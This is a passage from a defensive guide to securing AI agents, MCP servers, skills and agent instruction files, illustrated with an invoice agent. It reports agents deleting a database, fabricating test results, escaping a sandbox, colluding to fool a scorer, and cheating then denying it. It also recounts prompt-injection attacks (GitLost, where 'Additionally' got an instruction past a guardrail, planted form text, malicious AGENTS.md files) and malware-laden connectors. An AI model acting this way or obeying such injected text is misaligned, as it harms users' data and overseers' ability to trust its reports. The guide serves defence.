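Write access needs a separate decision for each type of record. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how researchers used a no-code booking agent to obtain credit card data and book a trip for $0. A booking agent needs to read prices and create bookings, but has no obvious reason to set prices or read other customers' card details. Builders often grant access to a whole table because the platform makes that easier than choosing individual fields.

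An agent's credentials should expire when its task is complete. The guidance recommends using such credentials in place of permanent keys, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. If someone steals a token that lasts an hour, they have at most an hour to use it. A short lifetime gives much less protection against prompt injection, because the agent carries out the attacker's instruction while its own token is still valid. It can also cause failures, such as when a token expires halfway through a nightly run, so renewal has to be automatic.

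Permissions also need regular review. In the guidance's procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and supplier mail. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's full access, alters contracts and approves payments. The activity sets off no alerts because it appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

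A quarterly review can compare the permissions an agent has with the ones it has used. A permission unused for three months is a candidate for removal, once staff have checked that the agent doesn't need it for the annual accounts.

### The Five Eyes advice and the case for wider use

The guidance divides the risks into five categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice agent.

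| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | More access than the task needs; stolen or imitated identities | The agent can open its builder's whole mailbox |
| Design and configuration | Unsafe set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up | The agent can still open a folder after losing permission |
| Behaviour | Unintended shortcuts, misleading reports, manipulation by attackers | The agent marks disputed invoices as settled to empty its queue |
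| Structural | Faults that spread between connected agents and tools | A forecasting agent copies a wrong total |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace or explain | Three agents handled a payment, and no log shows which one set the amount |

Its main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. Taken literally, the advice rules out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and prepares payments.

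Vendors argue that good controls make wider use of agents safe. For example, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says that isolation, limits on output and comprehensive logging help teams safely run Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets agents work on software projects. It describes maintainers waking up to documentation fixes and new tests. Not using agents also has a downside for a company with a backlog of such work.

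Some independent evidence supports the vendors. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. But no agent in the catalogued incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. Monitoring may still catch an incident too late to prevent harm, for example after the agent has sent a payment.

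The two positions are closer than they first appear. The guidance describes controls for high-stakes actions, including approval by several agents and a person. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's autonomy in stages, only as evidence accumulates, which is sensible for any team that hasn't run an agent before. A company with tested controls can reasonably go further, but it should judge each action separately. For example, it might let an agent read invoices and draft payments but not release the payments.

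### GitLost: a public request that opened a private repository

On 7 July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack it called GitLost, which tested GitHub's controls. Software teams store code on GitHub in projects called repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can usually report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue", a short text much like a support ticket.

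According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma tested a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting and included instructions for the agent in the text. GitHub's automation assigned the issue, and the assignment started the workflow. The agent then fetched README files from one public and one private repository and posted them in a public comment. An attacker would have needed only the ability to open the issue, with no other access to the organisation.

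GitHub's guardrails blocked the instruction when it stood alone. But Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model followed the instruction when it began with "Additionally", apparently treating it as part of a task already under way.

Noma used only its own repositories, so GitLost shows what was possible with this configuration, and nobody has identified a victim. Expert Insights attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and an easily bypassed guardrail. GitHub's advice already called for least privilege and for sending privileged write operations through separate jobs. Those jobs limit which kinds of output an agent can produce, but this workflow was meant to post comments, so the limit would not have blocked a comment with the wrong contents.

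The pattern was also more than a year old. In May 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner in which an issue in a public repository caused an agent to leak private information through GitHub's MCP server. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi describes the underlying mismatch between the agent's input, which came from a public repository, and its permissions, which extended across the organisation.

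The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code. Customers can still change the configuration, and an agent that answers public issues should be able to read only the repository where the issue appears. If it needs other files, the team can copy approved ones there. Having an employee assign each issue would add a check, but the employee would have to read the whole text first and could still miss an attack, since the request in Noma's test looked routine.

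### Forms that anyone can fill in

In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed similar attacks on agents that process web forms. One affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the attacker typed instructions into a public form for prospective customers. When the agent processed the entry, it followed the instructions and emailed out data about other prospects.

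The other attack used a SharePoint form connected to an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Text in the form triggered the agent's connected actions, which sent customer data to the attacker's email address. The flaw, CVE-2026-21520, had a severity score of 7.5. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported it on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, but the patch did not fully prevent data theft.

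The vulnerability record was easy to overlook. Microsoft published it on 22 January under the title *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), almost three months before Capsule's findings became news. An administrator who read only the title would probably not have thought to check public forms.

In both cases, the agent had access that its task probably didn't require. An agent that records a new enquiry has to read it and create one record. It doesn't need to search existing records or send mail to an address the visitor chooses. If another agent later needs those abilities to prepare a sales call, it can work from the fields of the saved record, although a free-text field may still carry the attacker's instructions. Limits on length and format help for fields such as names and phone numbers, but a comments field has to accept ordinary sentences.

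Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. This is reasonable, but an administrator may be tempted to turn it off for an agent that sends hundreds of routine confirmation emails a day. It would be safer to restrict those emails to a fixed template with no text from the model.

### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary task. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he had worked with the agent for nine days and had told it to freeze the code. When he came back, it had deleted his database of business contacts.

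The agent's account of events was unreliable too. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent fabricated test results and wrongly said the database could not be rolled back. Replit recovered the data, but Lemkin might not have tried to get it back if he had accepted the agent's answer.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. But the agent could still write to the live database, so this code freeze depended on the model following his instruction. A technical freeze would have removed the agent's write access until Lemkin restored it.

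*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much such instructions help. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more after receiving such instructions. Some cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system. Written rules are worth having, but a company shouldn't use them in place of permissions.

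A more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

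An office agent is unlikely to behave like this, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test that required hacking. But no outsider had directed the attack, and the isolation failed. For an ordinary agent with access to company systems, it makes sense to test the network block separately by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user reports of incidents, of which 622 involve destructive actions. About 79% of all the reports describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many agent runs went well.

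### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

If a chat assistant misreads a German invoice for 1.250 euros as one euro and 25 cents, an employee may notice, but an agent may enter the wrong amount in a payment file and continue. According to the guidance, models can fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but made-up information, which other agents may then accept as fact.

Errors also accumulate over a series of actions. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

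P = 1 − pⁿ

For five steps at 99% reliability, this gives 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, so about 5% of runs contain an error.

| Steps in a run | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

Suppose the invoice agent takes five steps per invoice and handles 200 invoices a week. If each step is 99% reliable, about ten invoices a week will contain an error. If the finance system compares each invoice with the purchase order and catches nine errors in ten, about one a week will get through. This check costs little to run because it needs no AI.

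An agent's errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will probably misread every invoice from that supplier, so a month without problems can end with 30 wrong payments in a day. A daily limit on the number and total value of payments restricts the damage that such a series of errors, or an attacker, can do.

Sometimes an agent does what someone asked but misses the purpose. In the guidance's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The task description should list what the agent must not change, and the agent's permissions should enforce as many of those limits as possible.

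### Agents that cheat or leave things out

When an agent satisfies a check without properly doing the work, researchers call it reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

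OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Margins this wide make it impossible to rank models with similar scores, but they don't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

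A company that builds its own agent can use these figures when choosing a model. Google's models appear near both ends of the range, so the company should also find out whether its automation platform can switch models without notice.

An agent with a low cheating rate may still fail to report everything it should. For example, a monthly report can look complete even though the agent left out a branch whose figures it couldn't open.

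Asking an agent afterwards what it did is not a dependable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models cyber security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Comparing the agent's report with the system in which it worked is a better check. If the agent reports 200 processed invoices and the finance system shows 196 new entries, someone should look for the other four.

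### Approvals that people still read

One way to stop an agent from taking a wrong action is to have a person approve its actions first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections or deleting critical records. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because the agent could decide wrongly.

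Requiring a person to approve every step doesn't work. The invoice agent would send the approver 1,000 requests a week, five for each of 200 invoices. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than five and a half hours, and about 990 would be correct. The approver would soon learn that clicking "approve" is almost always right and stop reading the requests. Administrators know this approval fatigue from sign-in prompts, where attackers who have a user's password send repeated requests until the user accepts one.

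The invoice agent could instead ask for approval when a supplier's bank details change, a payment goes to a new supplier, or an amount exceeds a limit. This might produce a dozen requests a week, few enough for someone to phone the supplier about each change of bank details. The phone number should come from the existing supplier record, since an attacker who sent false bank details may also have sent a false phone number.

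The approval screen matters as much as the number of requests. If it shows only the agent's summary, injected text may have shaped what the approver reads. The screen should show the old and new account numbers, the amount and the recipient, all taken directly from the proposed transaction, and link to the original invoice. A team can test its approvers by adding one harmless but clearly wrong request each month. If someone approves it, the team probably needs fewer requests or a clearer screen.

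A second AI agent can take over some of the checking. The guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. This saves time, but agents with a shared record can also copy each other's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

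Rejecting a bad solution only partly solves the problem if other agents can still read it. Operators should remove rejected work from the agents' shared record and keep a copy for investigators. They should also start new tasks with a clean record, though this offers limited protection when the same agents continue. In Vaid's experiments, agents were given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

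### Making mistakes reversible

Reviewers will miss some mistakes, so it matters whether someone can undo them. Lemkin lost little data in the end because Replit could restore the database. *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, March 2026) links to a report of a coding agent that deleted 2.5 years of records along with the snapshots. Backups don't protect against an agent that has permission to delete them. At least one copy should be in an account that the agent can't reach, and someone should practise restoring it.

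Reversibility can also decide which actions need approval.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply or payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | None beyond normal permissions |
| Change a record that keeps earlier versions | Usually, if someone notices in time | Log the change; check samples |
| Delete a file | Only from a recycle bin or backup | Move to a recycle bin the agent can't empty |
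| Send mail or post publicly | No | Fixed recipients and templates; otherwise approval |
| Release a payment | Sometimes, with the bank's help | Approval by a person |

An agent that can only read and post can still do irreversible harm by disclosing private information. This risk is easy to overlook because disclosure doesn't damage anything inside the company. The agent in GitLost changed no private files, but deleting its comment wouldn't have taken the text back from anyone who had already copied it.

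A delay can make some actions reversible. If the invoice agent's replies wait in the outbox for 30 minutes and its payments wait until the next morning, staff can stop a bad batch. The delay causes little inconvenience for supplier payments. A delay would be useless for an agent that blocks attacks on the network, because a late response may cause more harm than a wrong one. Such an agent can act at once if its blocks expire automatically after an hour.

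### The invoice agent, rebuilt

The same agent can do most of its work with much less access.

| Setting | As built | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The builder's account | Its own account, limited to the invoice mailbox and supplier data |
| Tools | Mail to any address; changes to any supplier record | Replies to the address on record; proposed changes to bank details |
| Write access | Changes supplier records and prepares payments | Creates payment drafts; a person releases them |
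| Credentials | The builder's OAuth token | A new token for each run |
| Approval | None | Changed bank details, new suppliers, large amounts |
| Recovery | No plan | Overnight delay, earlier versions of records, a separate backup |

An attacker who takes over a real supplier's mailbox could still inject an instruction to send a competitor's prices, and the agent's reply would go to the attacker. Giving the agent access only to the record of the supplier whose invoice it is processing would prevent this leak. The program that starts each run can enforce this limit by looking up the supplier before the model reads the invoice.

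The rebuilt agent can begin by drafting entries that staff compare with their own. If it completes 300 runs without an error, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent that failed in 1% of runs would produce such a streak only about one time in twenty. At 200 invoices a week, this trial takes a week and a half. The trial measures performance on the invoices suppliers normally send, and an attacker will send one quite unlike them. An error-free trial is therefore a good reason to check fewer drafts by hand, but it doesn't justify letting the agent release payments.

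## Connectors, tool servers and self-hosted AI software

Even the rebuilt invoice agent depends on software that other people wrote. One program connects it to the mailbox, that program uses dozens of smaller packages, and a token gives the agent access to the finance system. Software teams call these dependencies a supply chain, and an attacker who controls any part of it may not need to manipulate the model. IT departments already vet new server software and suppliers' access, but they can easily miss connectors because a single user can add one in a few minutes.

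### Installing an MCP server

An MCP server can run on the user's computer or on a supplier's. To add a local one, the user, or a coding agent acting for them, adds a few lines to the AI application's configuration file. The lines contain the server's name, the command that starts it and its settings, which often include a key or password. The application runs that command the next time it starts. Many commands use a package runner, such as npx for JavaScript or uvx for Python, which downloads the program from a public registry and runs it immediately.

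A local MCP server is an ordinary program running under the user's account. It can open every file the user can, including the browser's saved sessions, and can usually contact any internet address. MCP defines the messages that the application and the server exchange but does not restrict what else the server can do, so a server that offers weather forecasts can read the payroll folder if the user can.

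To connect to a remote server, the user enters its web address and normally signs in through OAuth. The server cannot open files on the user's laptop, but it receives whatever the model writes into its tool calls. The customer also cannot check which code the server runs, since it may differ from what the operator has published.

When the application connects to either kind, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and the orchestrator places these in the context window so that the model can choose a tool. The server's author can therefore influence the model before the user asks anything, even if the model never calls any of the server's tools. A dishonest author could use a description to tell the model to copy all outgoing mail to an "archive" address, and the model might do so with a separate mail tool that the company trusts.

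Administrators can read a server's tool descriptions before approving it, but the server's operator can change them afterwards. Microsoft recommends a gateway that stores the approved descriptions and detects changes, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). A company with two or three servers can save the descriptions in a file and compare them with the current ones every month.

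Dhamsania also reports that attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when Palo Alto Networks' researchers connected five MCP servers to one agent. This figure often appears in sales material, but Dhamsania takes it from another vendor's article and doesn't describe the test's design, so a company can't use it to decide how many servers are too many.

### Fake servers that ran malware at start-up

On 26 November 2026, the security firm Apiiro described two MCP servers on GitHub that were advertised as tools for checking users' points on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Apiiro ran one on an isolated Windows machine. About 18 seconds after starting, the server downloaded an encrypted program and loaded it into memory. On a later start, it reached this stage in about seven seconds.

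The agent had not called any tool by then, so a request for the user's approval would have come too late. The attack did not involve prompt injection or a flaw in the agent. The user only had to follow the server's instructions to copy it from GitHub and add it to the agent's configuration.

The malware included a program that replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900, but this is not a measure of victims' losses. Apiiro did not say how many victims there were. The malware is also a risk to companies that own no cryptocurrency, because its other part, a password stealer named Beretta, also took browser data, password databases and chat sessions.

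Popularity on GitHub did not indicate that a project was safe. One of the operation's projects ranked first in 18 of 54 plausible developer searches. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 live projects in the operation, of which GitHub had removed 17 by the date of Apiiro's report.

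Analysts can look for a file named `msedgeview.dll` in the user's `AppData\Local\Microsoft\EdgeWebView` folder, where the real Edge browser does not put a file with that name. If they find it, they should treat every saved password and open session on that computer as stolen, and change the passwords from a different machine.

This operation was one of several. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or as skills, the add-ons that give an agent instructions for a task. These fakes appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island, which sells a secure browser, worries most that an agent looking for a new capability may find and choose a fake by itself. The security firm Straiker studied a copied MCP server for the Oura health ring that led to the same kind of password stealer. The malware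 created a scheduled task disguised as Realtek audio software so that it would survive a restart.

A malicious server can also do damage without containing anything that looks like malware. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes a copy of the mail company Postmark's server that had the same name as the genuine project. A developer had added a line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's own server. A virus scanner would treat this as normal behaviour for a mail tool. An administrator could spot the extra recipient on each message in the mail service's log.

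### Abandoned servers and changing packages

Non-malicious MCP servers also become dangerous when nobody maintains them. Glow Labs examined real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Glow Labs selected only sessions with a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose one.

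In one documented case, a user wanted a GitHub connection, and the agent chose an old example MCP server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The example's archive page warns that it will get no security updates. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) suggests that this happens because an old tool may have ten years of articles and code examples in the training data, while its replacement has six months. Looking up the package first doesn't always prevent this. In another session, the agent found a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

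Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An injected instruction can make the agent use this server to start any program on the computer, even though the user approved only web browsing. Glow Labs knows of no attack that has used the flaw. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and will not fix it. Even so, the deprecated packages in the study have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected computers is probably far lower.

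The usual way to prevent unwanted updates is to pin a program, which means naming the exact version to install. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found that pinning can fail for MCP servers. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, describes a server on an administrator's workstation that was pinned to one release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of packages, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handled encryption.

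The pin fixed the server's own version, but the launcher, uvx, selected the server's dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the installation. If an attacker takes over one of those packages for an hour, any computer that rebuilds during that hour can run the attacker's code. In June 2026, a self-spreading program infected packages with MCP-related names on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The MCP servers on Corelight's workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the SIEM, so malicious code there would have had broad access to those systems.

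Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetched packages from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample doesn't represent all MCP servers, but it includes ones that vendors recommend to their customers.

Corelight solved the problem on five servers by installing each one once from a lock file and then starting the installed copy directly. A lock file lists every package with its exact version and a checksum. The five servers started 457 times in the next two weeks without any change in their packages. But frozen packages miss security fixes. On one server, 40 packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone has to check the listed packages for known flaws and rebuild the list, perhaps monthly for a server that reads a wiki and daily for one that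 can change the firewall.

### What a registry listing is worth

Users often find MCP servers in public registries that resemble app stores. *Welcome to the Jungle* (Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security, The Hacker News, 2026) describes OX's survey of 15,465 servers listed in five registries. OX found no vetting, so anyone could publish a server.

The survey's measurements concern where the servers run. After removing duplicates, OX had 5,095 different hostnames.

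| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| No longer resolve to a server | 2.3% | 117 |
| Connected through consumer tunnelling services, probably from home computers | 0.45% | 23 |
| On expired domains that anyone can buy | 0.1% | 6 |

Hosting a server outside the United States isn't a security flaw, and a European company may well prefer it. The six expired domains are the most alarming finding, because a stranger could buy one for $4 to $12 a year and receive requests from every agent that still uses the old address. The survey does not show how many of the servers contain malicious code.

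### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

When a user starts a coding agent in a folder, the agent reads standing instructions from files there. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain how to test a project or which tools to prefer.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, 22 October 2026) describes a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes, but near the end it contained an instruction for Codex to install a known malicious package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped the installation before any code ran. The company never found out how the file got there.

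The researchers did show one way it could have happened. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose the file's name. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026), the news site BleepingComputer tried this and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file with only a notification, while Brave asked first. The method works only if the user then starts a coding agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it up.

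In Forever Security's tests, the planted file worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file also made Codex add a tool server to its settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again when the user opened Codex in another folder. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code. It tried to redirect the agent's traffic and obtained a login token in about half the tests. Because the two attacks had different aims, the results don't show precisely how much safer Claude Code is.

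OpenAI and Anthropic bear some responsibility, although Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because the agents followed an instruction file as designed. Windows and macOS normally mark files that came from the web, and a coding agent could ask the user before obeying a marked file. Until agents do this, staff should start them only in project folders. Administrators can search Downloads folders for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and check Codex's `config.toml` for servers that nobody recognises.

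A project folder from a stranger can also contain a planted file. Waizman reported in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (July 2026) that Codex, when running unattended, carried out an attacker's instructions from a project's AGENTS.md before it began the user's task. Other configuration files carry the same risk without involving a model. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json`, a file that the code editor VS Code reads when a user opens a folder. It was designed to fetch and run code from the web. Software teams should review changes to all these files as carefully as changes to the program itself.

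### Skills that bring their own code

Besides written instructions, a skill can include scripts that the agent runs. In Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, a skill can contain up to 20 additional files. Users can upload skills they found online and share them with colleagues.

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* demonstrates an attack through a skill from the internet. A user asked Cowork to compare a contract with a proposal using the skill. One of the skill's scripts produced a proper comparison but also contacted the researchers' server, bypassing the sandbox that should have blocked the connection.

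The researchers could then send commands to the sandbox and read the results. They listed the user's Outlook messages and retrieved an email thread about a business deal. They could also have reached SharePoint files, chat history and connected services. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the script kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

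A skill can also become malicious later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. A company should keep its own copy of each approved skill and have someone compare new versions with it. Most office skills need only written instructions, so an administrator can refuse any skill that contains scripts unless a developer has read the scripts.

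### Langflow and other self-hosted platforms

Companies that run AI software on their own servers to keep their data in-house have to secure and update it themselves. Langflow, an open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, illustrates the risk of unsafe defaults.

On 28 October 2026, IBM published a security bulletin on flaws in Langflow OSS 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to the summary in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026), two of the flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 and could be exploited without an account.

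The first flaw, CVE-2026-93680, was in the auto-login feature, which was on by default. Anyone who sent a request to the feature's address received a session with full administrator rights. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of these sessions, but Langflow still issued them without requiring a login. The second flaw, CVE-2026-110186, let the attacker use such a session to reach Langflow's MCP tools, create a workflow containing Python code and have the server run it, without needing a model to make a mistake.

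Even with auto-login off, a third flaw, scored 8.8, allowed an ordinary account to run commands on the server through Langflow's built-in assistant. Version 1.13.0 fixes all of these flaws, and IBM offers no temporary workaround. Before updating, administrators need to back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files, and give existing users a way to sign in with a password. Otherwise they may lock themselves out.

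Trent found no confirmed attacks by early November, but a public testing tool already included a module for the sign-in flaw. Criminals had used an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in ransomware campaigns. A server reachable from the internet before the update needs an investigation as well as a patch, because it probably held model keys and passwords for internal systems, and the update does not change those.

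The same mistake occurs in smaller tools. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, does not require a password by default. Many MCP servers accept connections from the whole network even though only programs on the same computer need to connect. Administrators can check which ports AI software is listening on and restrict that software to 127.0.0.1, which other computers cannot reach. If an MCP server must be available over the network, it should require sign-in before listing its tools.

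Older MCP servers may not support a standard sign-in, because MCP had no authorisation rules when it launched in November 2024 and only gained them in March 2025. A revision in June 2025 tied each token to the service it was meant for, to stop malicious servers from collecting tokens for other services. Staff can quickly find out what protection is missing by asking the supplier which dated version of MCP its server supports.

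### Tokens that suppliers hold

When a company connects an AI service to its own systems, the supplier usually stores an OAuth token. In August 2025 attackers stole such tokens from Drift, the software company Salesloft's chat assistant for sales websites. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases.

Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers didn't need a password or a second factor, because each token represented a sign-in that the customer had already completed. They had got into Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, and from there into the systems where Drift kept its tokens.

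The attackers then searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys. Support cases often contain both, because customers paste them in when asking for help. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, which stopped further copying but did not invalidate the passwords the attackers already had.

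The attackers also tried the sign-in provider Okta, but failed because its Salesforce account accepted the Drift connection only from approved internet addresses. This setting is worth using wherever the supplier can provide a stable list of addresses. Drift's customers could also have reduced the damage by giving Drift access to sales contacts but not to support cases.

The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. Marc David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that an attacker found a flaw in the server, read session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of log entries. The customers already trusted Mittwald, so checking the connector's publisher would not have protected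 them. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions might have limited the damage.

A malicious server can also steal credentials during sign-in. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a flaw in the official Python kit for writing MCP programs let a server redirect the OAuth exchange. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix. A company that wrote its own MCP client needs to check which version of the kit the client uses, because no app store will update it.

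### Keeping secrets away from the model

Developers sometimes put a database password in the system prompt so the agent can use it. The model may repeat the password to a user even if the prompt forbids it. The password may also end up in chat logs, the provider's records and the transcripts that developers share when something breaks. A prompt should contain nothing that would cause harm if a user published it.

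The same mistake is less obvious in tool settings. A key in an MCP configuration file isn't normally in the context window, but a coding agent that can open files may read it, and so can any malware on the laptop. Developers also copy these files into shared repositories. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that the most common ways of connecting agents to company systems exposed highly privileged secrets.

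It is safer to keep the key in a secret store. The model requests a tool call, such as "look up supplier 4127", and a separate program fetches the key, makes the call and returns only the result. An injected instruction can still make the model misuse the tool within its limits, but it can't make the model reveal the key. Willison lists this separation as a benefit of MCP, along with control over which services an agent can reach and a record of what it did. He sees little use for MCP when a coding agent already has unrestricted internet access and can call services directly.

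The administrator should replace any key that has been in a prompt or a shared file, because moving it to a secret store doesn't make earlier copies safe.

### Stolen model keys and runaway costs

A company that builds its own assistant pays the model provider for each token, and an API key identifies whose account to charge. Anyone with the key can run up charges on that account. The security firm Sysdig, which named this abuse "LLMjacking" in May 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Depending on the provider, a stolen key may also give access to files the company has stored with it.

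The basic formula is requests × tokens × price. Providers charge different prices for the text the model receives and the text it writes, so a more exact version is

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

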